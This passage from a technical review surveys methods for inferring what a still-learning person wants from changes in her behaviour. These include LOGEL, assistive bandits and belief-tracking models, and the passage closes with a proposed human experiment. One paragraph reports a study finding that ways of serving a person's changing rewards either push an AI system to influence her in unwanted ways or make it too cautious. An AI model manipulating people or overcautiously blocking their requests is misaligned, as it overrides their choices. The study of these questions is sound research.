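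The comparison wasn't quite even, because LOGEL's observer was given a short list of suitable features, while the other observer had to learn the whole reward with a neural network. For the hopper, the features were just the distance moved and the effort used. A person's goals don't come with such a list, and Ramponi and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen features can lead the observer to misunderstand what the learner wants.

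Every learner in both papers was an algorithm. Ramponi and colleagues planned to apply LOGEL to people learning to drive a new circuit, but they report no human data.

### Later versions of the idea

*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the method of Jacq and colleagues to several agents that learn at the same time. Each agent knows its own reward and tries to infer the others', as two self-driving cars from different companies might when sharing a road. The agents all use soft policy improvement. Because they update simultaneously, an update that would have helped an agent against its opponents' old policies may hurt it against their new ones. This doesn't affect the inference, because it depends on how the agents update, not on whether they improve.

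Caliskan and colleagues tested this with two simulated agents on a 3 × 3 grid. The correlations between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.42 to 0.59. Some of that agreement may be because the rewards in the experiment were similar to each other. When they checked the recovered rewards against a different reward function from the study, the correlations were still 0.32 and 0.40, compared with 0.47 and 0.55 for the correct ones.

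They also proved a bound for a single learner that lets the observer check the inferred reward. The observer uses that reward to predict the learner's next policy. If every predicted log-probability is within δ of the true one, the inferred reward is within δτ(1 + γ) of the true reward, apart from shaping. With the τ of 0.3 and γ of 0.96 that Jacq and colleagues used in their grid, predictions accurate to within about 10% of each probability would put the inferred reward within about 0.06 of the true one. The bound holds only if the learner makes soft policy improvements, but an observer could compare predicted and actual policy changes under any assumed learning rule.

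*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) keeps LOGEL's assumption of gradient steps but replaces the list of features with a neural network that represents the reward. The observer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance what the learner might care about. But the method assumes that she uses REINFORCE and that the observer knows her learning rate, which nobody knows for a person.

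Sivakumar and colleagues also handle learners who update after every trajectory, by grouping consecutive trajectories into bundles and cloning one policy from each. A larger bundle contains more data, but it also mixes policies that differ more. They tried this on a 7 × 7 grid with 5,000 trajectories in bundles of 15. An agent trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, close to the original learner's 57.5. The first 750 trajectories were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward.

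The results depended on the form of policy the observer assumed. The learner's policy was a network with 16 hidden units. Assuming 8 or 24 units made no difference, but assuming 32 reduced the average to 46.9, and adding a layer reduced it to 52.2. Someone observing a human learner has no way to know the correct form, and people's policies probably differ from any of these networks by more than a few units.

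Sivakumar and colleagues offer a bound on the cloning error, but it isn't useful for their own experiment. With their discount factor of 0.999 and bundles of 15, the bound guarantees something only if the policy changes by less than about 0.002 percentage points from one trajectory to the next. Over 5,000 trajectories, the policy could then change by at most 9 percentage points in total, which is too little to learn the task. The case for bundling therefore rests on the simulation. Among LOGEL's tests, only Ramponi and colleagues' first grid experiment gave the observer the learner's policy parameters, although Sivakumar and colleagues write as if the tests generally did.

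Like most of the other tests, the grid test also scores the recovered reward by how well an agent trained on it performs. This is a weakness because rewards that produce the same good behaviour in one task can produce different behaviour in another. To help a person in new situations, an assistant would need to infer the reward itself correctly.

Neither extension tested a human learner. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, replace the update rule with weaker assumptions, but their results are purely theoretical. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) uses demonstrations from a person who is still learning, such as her first attempts to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control. It fits a flexible model of how her internal model changes from one moment to the next, rather than assuming an update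 rule.

*Can you see how I learn?* (2025) does report human data, but on people as observers rather than learners. They watched reinforcement-learning robots and described what they thought was going on, making inferences about the robots' goals, knowledge, decision-making and ways of learning. Early on, they often thought that a robot lacked knowledge or was exploring its surroundings, but these inferences almost disappeared later. The observers were therefore inferring the robots' goals and how they learned at the same time, whereas an observer using LOGEL assumes how the learner learns.

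## What the observer gets wrong when people learn differently, and weaker assumptions

People depart from gradient learning in many ways, but only some would mislead an observer who assumes they follow it. LOGEL infers the reward from the direction in which a person's behaviour changes, so it infers the wrong reward when that direction differs from the gradient.

A wrong step size does little harm, because LOGEL recovers only the relative sizes of the weights and estimates a separate learning rate for each change in the policy. But all the policy's parameters share that rate. If some parameters change faster than others, as the mice's bias changed faster than their sensitivity, the direction of the policy change is different too.

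### Learning that goes the wrong way

When vision is mirror-reversed, people's errors grow at first. Suppose an observer lists one feature, minus half the squared distance from the target, and has to find its weight w. A positive weight means that the person wants to hit the target. If her aim is μ to one side, the gradient is −wμ, which points back towards the target. But in the earlier example of adaptation under a mirror, her aim moves 8% further away on each trial. An observer who assumes a positive learning rate α therefore solves

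−αŵμ = 0.08μ, so ŵ = −0.08/α

The weight is negative, and he concludes that she is trying to miss. More trials of this kind only make him more confident.

Watching for longer may help if she eventually recovers. With small steps and a constant learning rate, the sum of GᵀΔ in LOGEL's formula is the total change in the features. So with one feature, the inferred weight is positive if she ends up closer to the target than she started. This also helps explain why LOGEL can work for learners who improve without following the gradient.

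However, LOGEL normally estimates the learning rates, and then a slow recovery may not stop it from inferring that she wanted to miss. It can treat either the growing errors or the recovery as a period when she hardly learned, and it uses whichever interpretation leaves the smaller squared mismatch. Suppose her error grows from 2° to 9.3° over 20 trials, then falls to 1° in equal steps over 200 trials. Ignoring the growth would leave a mismatch of 3.2 squared degrees, and ignoring the recovery would leave 0.3. LOGEL would therefore ignore the recovery and still infer that she wanted to miss.

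### The right order but the wrong distances

A natural-gradient learner moves towards higher reward, but an observer who assumes that the learner follows the plain gradient can misjudge how much she cares about each option. Suppose the learner has a softmax policy and takes an average natural-gradient step with a learning rate of 1. The difference between her preferences for any two options then changes by the difference between their rewards. The table shows the changes with the preferences centred so that they sum to zero.

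| Option | Choice probability | True reward | Change in preference | Inferred reward, relative to her average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.625 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | +0.5 | 5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain gradient, each preference would change by the option's probability times the difference between its reward and her average reward. The observer therefore divides each change by the option's probability. He correctly ranks B first, C second and A last, but he thinks the reward gap between B and C is eight times the gap between C and A, when the two are equal.

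An assistant that relied on these numbers could make poor choices for her. She should be indifferent between C for certain and an even chance of A or B, since both are worth 0.5 on average, but the assistant would value the gamble at about 2.2 and C at 0.

The observer can even get the order of the options wrong. If the rewards for A, B and C were 1, 0 and 0.75, the same calculation would give 0.52, −5.83 and 1.67, putting C above A. He expects the preference for a common option to change a lot, so when it changes only moderately, he infers that she doesn't like the option much.

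The observer can't detect his mistake from a single change, because some set of rewards fits it perfectly, but he can from several. If the learner in the table took a step with a learning rate of 2, she would then choose A, B and C about 44%, 41% and 15% of the time. From her next step, the observer would infer that the gaps have a ratio of about 1.1 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. If he fits each change separately and the rewards seem to shift, he has reason to doubt the learning rule he assumed, unless what she wants has changed.

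### Jumps, private rewards and beliefs

A sudden change in behavior misleads the observer only a little if it is toward the best option. The learner in the earlier example chose A, B and C 20%, 60% and 20% of the time out of habit, when only A gave a reward. If someone tells her this, she might jump to choosing A 98% of the time and the others 1% each. An observer who assumes she took one large gradient step will correctly infer that A is by far the best. He will wrongly infer that B is better than C, but only by about 9% of the gap between A and C.

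Jumps are more misleading when a person is searching. Someone who tries each key on a ring in turn switches to a new key before she knows whether it works. An observer who sees only her actions may think she found each key rewarding. If she switches in the middle of a batch of recorded behaviour, the observer will also average what she did before and after the switch, and estimate a policy she never had.

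Habits lead the observer to infer false preferences in a simpler way. If every choice makes itself more likely by the same amount, the most common choice gains the most on average. The observer will infer that the learner likes it best, even if all the options give the same reward.

People may also have private rewards. A participant paid for accuracy may want to avoid effort too. If effort isn't on the observer's list of features, the observer will attribute its influence to features correlated with it, such as speed.

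What a person wants may change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. An observer who assumes a fixed reward would think Alice was learning what she had wanted all along. Even an observer with a complete record of her changing wishes might not know what the assistant should do. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing rewards an AI system should serve, and find that each either encourages the system to influence the person in unwanted ways or makes it too cautious.

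An observer can misjudge a learner's preferences when the learner acts on beliefs the observer doesn't share. If a driver takes another route because she heard on the radio that a road was closed, an observer who missed the broadcast could infer that she dislikes the road or enjoys the detour. LOGEL doesn't account for such information.

### Helping a person who is still learning

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied how a robot could help someone who is still learning what she likes. In each round, the person asks for one of several options, the robot decides which one she gets, and she sees the reward. The robot sees her requests but never the rewards.

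They proved that the robot can help if she most often asks for the option with the highest average payoff so far. The robot makes her try every option from time to time, though less and less often, so that her averages become accurate. Otherwise it gives her the option she has requested most. In the long run, the average loss per round, compared with always getting the best option, falls to zero. The proof doesn't assume a particular rule for how she adjusts her choices, but a person who chose mainly by habit could violate the condition.

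The occasional trials matter because a learner can give up on an option too soon. Suppose the better option gives no reward the first time, so a greedy learner stops asking for it. A robot that treats her as a slightly noisy expert will keep giving her the other option, and neither of them will discover the mistake.

Chan and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot assumes the wrong learning rule. They simulated people choosing among four options for 50 rounds, with a payoff of 1 or 0 in each round. The table shows how much the robot's help changed their total reward. A "mostly greedy" person picks the option with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. In Thompson sampling, a person chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance she gives it of being the best. The last learner in the table favours options that might turn out well, with some random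 variation.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot assumes the correct rule | Robot assumes mostly greedy | Robot assumes win-stay, lose-shift | Robot assumes a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.60 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic | +2.43 | +1.76 | −1.19 | +1.28 |

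Robots that treated the learner as an expert left three of the four simulated people worse off than if they had no help. Assuming the wrong learning rule usually did less harm, and the robot that expected a mostly greedy person helped all four. A designer may therefore not need to know the exact rule, but does need to choose one that does little harm when it is wrong. These results don't show how much harm it would do to assume that people learn by policy gradient, because none of the simulated people learned that way and none of the robots expected them to.

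A person who learns well isn't necessarily easy to help. Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor strategy on its own because it never stops returning to bad options. But each request the person makes reveals whether the last option gave a reward, so a robot that knows the person follows this rule can infer the rewards. With an ideal robot, the pair would do as well as the best possible learner.

A REINFORCE learner's choices reveal much less about her rewards. In the earlier two-option example, she repeats a choice 55% of the time after a reward and 45% of the time after no reward. If rewards come half the time, one choice carries about 0.007 bits of information about the last reward, compared with one bit under win-stay, lose-shift.

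In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) let the robot observe the rewards so that it can correct for a person's aversion to risk. This removes much of the difficulty, but an observer usually cannot observe what a person finds rewarding.

### Tracking what a person believes

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) tries to infer a decision-maker's changing beliefs as well as her goal. Each option's reward is a weighted sum of its features, but the decision-maker doesn't know the weights. She samples weights from her current beliefs and tends to choose the option that scores best with those weights.

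They offer two methods. The Bayesian one assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule after receiving rewards that the observer can't see. It alternates between two steps, sampling the hidden rewards and beliefs, then improving its estimates of the true weights and her starting beliefs. The other method assumes no particular learning rule, only that her beliefs are unlikely to change much from one decision to the next.

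Hüyük and colleagues tested both methods on simulated decision-makers who matched donated livers to patients. When the simulated learner used Thompson sampling, the Bayesian method estimated the learner's beliefs more accurately than the drift method (an error of 0.140 against 0.178). When the learner suddenly discovered the true weights, the drift method did better (0.150 against 0.234), even though it assumes gradual change. In that case, the Bayesian method was barely better than assuming that every feature mattered equally, which gave an error of 0.238.

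The drift method has a serious drawback, which is that it doesn't estimate the true weights. An observer can use it to find out what the person seemed to value at each stage, but not what she was learning to achieve. The Bayesian method does estimate them, but it lost its advantage when a learner discovered the true weights and then partly forgot them. Its error was 0.246, compared with 0.251 for a method that treated her as an expert throughout.

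Hüyük and colleagues also applied the drift method to real decisions about liver transplants. They found that two blood measures, creatinine and a clotting score called INR, became more important during the 2000s, after an official scoring system introduced in 2002 gave them heavy weights. The measures became less important as exceptions to the system grew more common, and more important again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The method detected these shifts without being given the dates. But the people allocating the livers may have been following new guidance rather than learning from results. Their true reward is also unknown, so we can't use these data to check whether the method would identify a person's goals.

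*IBCB* (2024) addresses a similar problem, in which a decision-maker updates her policy after each batch of choices. It finds the reward by solving a quadratic programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and works whether or not the policy includes random choices.

### Learning how people learn

Another approach is to estimate the learning process from data. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian and colleagues use a neural network to predict how a person's internal model of her task changes after each action. This internal model could include, for example, her idea of how quickly a robot arm responds. They train the network to make her recorded actions as probable as possible.

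The method relies on a strong assumption that a person always chooses nearly the best action according to her current internal model. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that if she is short-sighted instead, the network will infer false beliefs that make her actions look sensible. The same could happen with a REINFORCE learner, because she has no internal model to act on.

Tian and colleagues tested the method on people. Twelve participants learned to guide a robot arm around four goals with hand gestures, while the arm consistently drifted to one side. Their attempts provided the data for the network. Ten other people then used the arm with and without teaching from a robot that relied on the network. The robot exaggerated the drift at first so people would notice it. Their commands were closer to the best ones when the robot taught them (p = 0.001), although they didn't feel they had improved.

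This suggests that a learned model of people's learning can be useful, but the experiment didn't test whether such a model can reveal what people want. The researchers had told participants where to move the arm, so the network had to infer only what participants believed about the arm. The researchers also didn't compare the robot that used the learned model with one that assumed a fixed learning rule. That robot might also have exaggerated the drift and taught people just as well.

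### Assuming only that the learner gets there

Abdel Sadek and colleagues specify where learning must lead, but not the steps along the way. They analyse two assumptions separately. Under the *no-regret* assumption, the learner's total loss compared with always taking the best action has to grow more slowly than the number of choices T:

T max R(a) − Σ R(aₜ) ≤ f(T), where f(T)/T → 0

She can learn in any way as long as her average loss approaches zero. In a task with several situations, her loss is measured against the best policy from the start of the task.

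The observer can then eventually find the best action, but he is not guaranteed to learn anything else. The proof uses a learner who always chooses the first option. That option might pay 1 while the others pay nothing, or all the options might pay the same. She has no regret in either case, so the observer can't tell the two cases apart, however long he watches.

The other assumption is stronger. The learner chooses by a softmax, also called a Boltzmann policy, with probabilities proportional to exp(βR̂ₜ(a)). Here R̂ₜ is her current estimate of the rewards and β is a fixed number that sets how strongly she favours better options. Her estimates have to approach the true rewards quickly enough that

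Σ max |R̂ₜ(a) − R(a)| ≤ f(T)

where the maximum is over actions and f(T) grows no faster than some power of T below 1. In tasks with several situations, the same condition applies to her estimates of Q in each situation, counted over her visits to it.

The observer can now recover all the differences between the rewards. He counts how often she has chosen each option, takes the logarithms of the shares and divides by β. Early mistakes remain in the count but matter less as she makes more choices. Suppose A has a reward of 1, B and C have rewards of 0, and β is 1. For her first 100 choices, the learner follows an old habit of choosing A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. She then learns the true rewards and chooses A 58% of the time. After 1,000 choices in total, the observer estimates that A's reward exceeds B's by 0.76 and C's by 0.94, apart from sampling error. After 10,000 choices, the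 estimated differences are 0.98 and 0.99, close to the true value of 1.

This method can handle sudden jumps and many different learning rules because it doesn't depend on explaining the changes. But it doesn't use the early information that LOGEL uses, so the observer has to wait. The guarantee applies only once the learner has tried every option, and it is weak if she rarely chooses some of them. The observer must also know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that people with limited reasoning ability may never estimate the rewards perfectly.

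The Boltzmann assumption also excludes a simple policy-gradient learner. Without a reward for variety, she keeps moving towards always choosing the best option, so her choices never settle at the proportions that a fixed β predicts. She can satisfy the no-regret assumption if she doesn't get stuck, but then the observer is guaranteed to identify only the best action. If she follows the gradient, LOGEL can recover more than that.

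The no-regret assumption also rules out some plausible human behaviour. Suppose one option is rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. Someone who keeps choosing the better option only 70% of the time gets, on average, 0.12 fewer rewards per choice than if she always chose it, however long she continues. Someone who follows win-stay, lose-shift, repeating a choice after a reward and switching otherwise, also keeps falling short of what the better option would give.

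### What each assumption buys

| Method | What it assumes about the person | What the observer can recover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGEL | behaviour changes along the policy gradient | relative weights of the listed features, from early learning | a wrong direction can distort or reverse the weights |
| Chan and colleagues | she most often requests the option with the best record | the best option | the robot has to control what she tries |
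| Hüyük and colleagues, Bayesian | she updates by Bayes' rule | beliefs and true weights | little help with beliefs that jump |
| Hüyük and colleagues, drift | her beliefs change gradually | beliefs at each stage | no estimate of the true weights |
| Tian and colleagues | she acts almost optimally on her current internal model | changing beliefs or goals | a lot of data, and unusual behaviour may look like false beliefs |
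| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, no regret | her average loss disappears | the best action | no guarantee about the other rewards |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Boltzmann | her estimates become accurate and β is known | all reward differences | a long record, in which she keeps trying every option |

The best method for an observer depends on what he needs to know. To recommend a film, he may only need to know which one a person would like best. Helping her in a new situation requires knowing how she trades one thing off against another, and the methods that recover these trade-offs make stronger assumptions. None of these studies compared goals inferred from human learners with goals that the experimenters already knew.

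### A test on people with a known reward

Experimenters could make that comparison by paying people according to a hidden formula. Suppose participants slide a virtual puck towards a line and see only a score after each attempt. The score rises with accuracy for everyone. It also rises with the puck's speed for some people and falls with speed for others, while for the rest speed has no effect. Analysts who don't know the formula would receive the movements without the scores and try to recover each person's weights on accuracy and speed.

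The session could alternate between scored and unscored blocks of attempts. In the unscored blocks people would have no new rewards to learn from, so the analysts could record their policy while it stays roughly constant. An accurate estimate in the earlier three-option example needed 3,500 choices per stage, which could come from 35 people making 100 choices each, although pooling their choices could hide differences in how they learn.

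Participants will care about more than money. To allow for this, each person could learn the task twice, with the same pay for accuracy but different pay for speed. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 in both sessions, while speed has a weight of +0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. If a participant's private dislike of fast movements lowers her weight for speed by 0.2, her true weights for speed are +0.3 and −0.7, which still differ by 1, as the payments do. This works if her private tastes stay the same and she cares about accuracy only for the money. Half the participants should do the sessions in the opposite order, because what they learn in one may carry over to the other.

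The experiment should also vary how people learn. One group would see only the score, another would also see where the puck went, and a third would see the score and a mirror-reversed view of the puck. A fourth would be told the formula halfway through. If the gradient assumption is good enough for practical use, LOGEL should recover the weights in the score-only group. The mirrored group would show whether the inferred weight for accuracy changes sign, and the fourth group would show whether a sudden change misleads the observer.

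The analysts should fit LOGEL with both plain and natural gradients, along with methods that make weaker assumptions and suit the task, and a standard method that assumes expert behavior. They should compare the signs, order and ratios of the inferred weights with the payments, rather than check how well a simulated agent performs with those weights. They should also use the weights to predict what people do when the experimenters change the task. If the expert method, applied only to the last few blocks, recovers the payments as well as LOGEL does from the whole record, then the only benefit of assuming gradient steps is that the observer gets an answer earlier.
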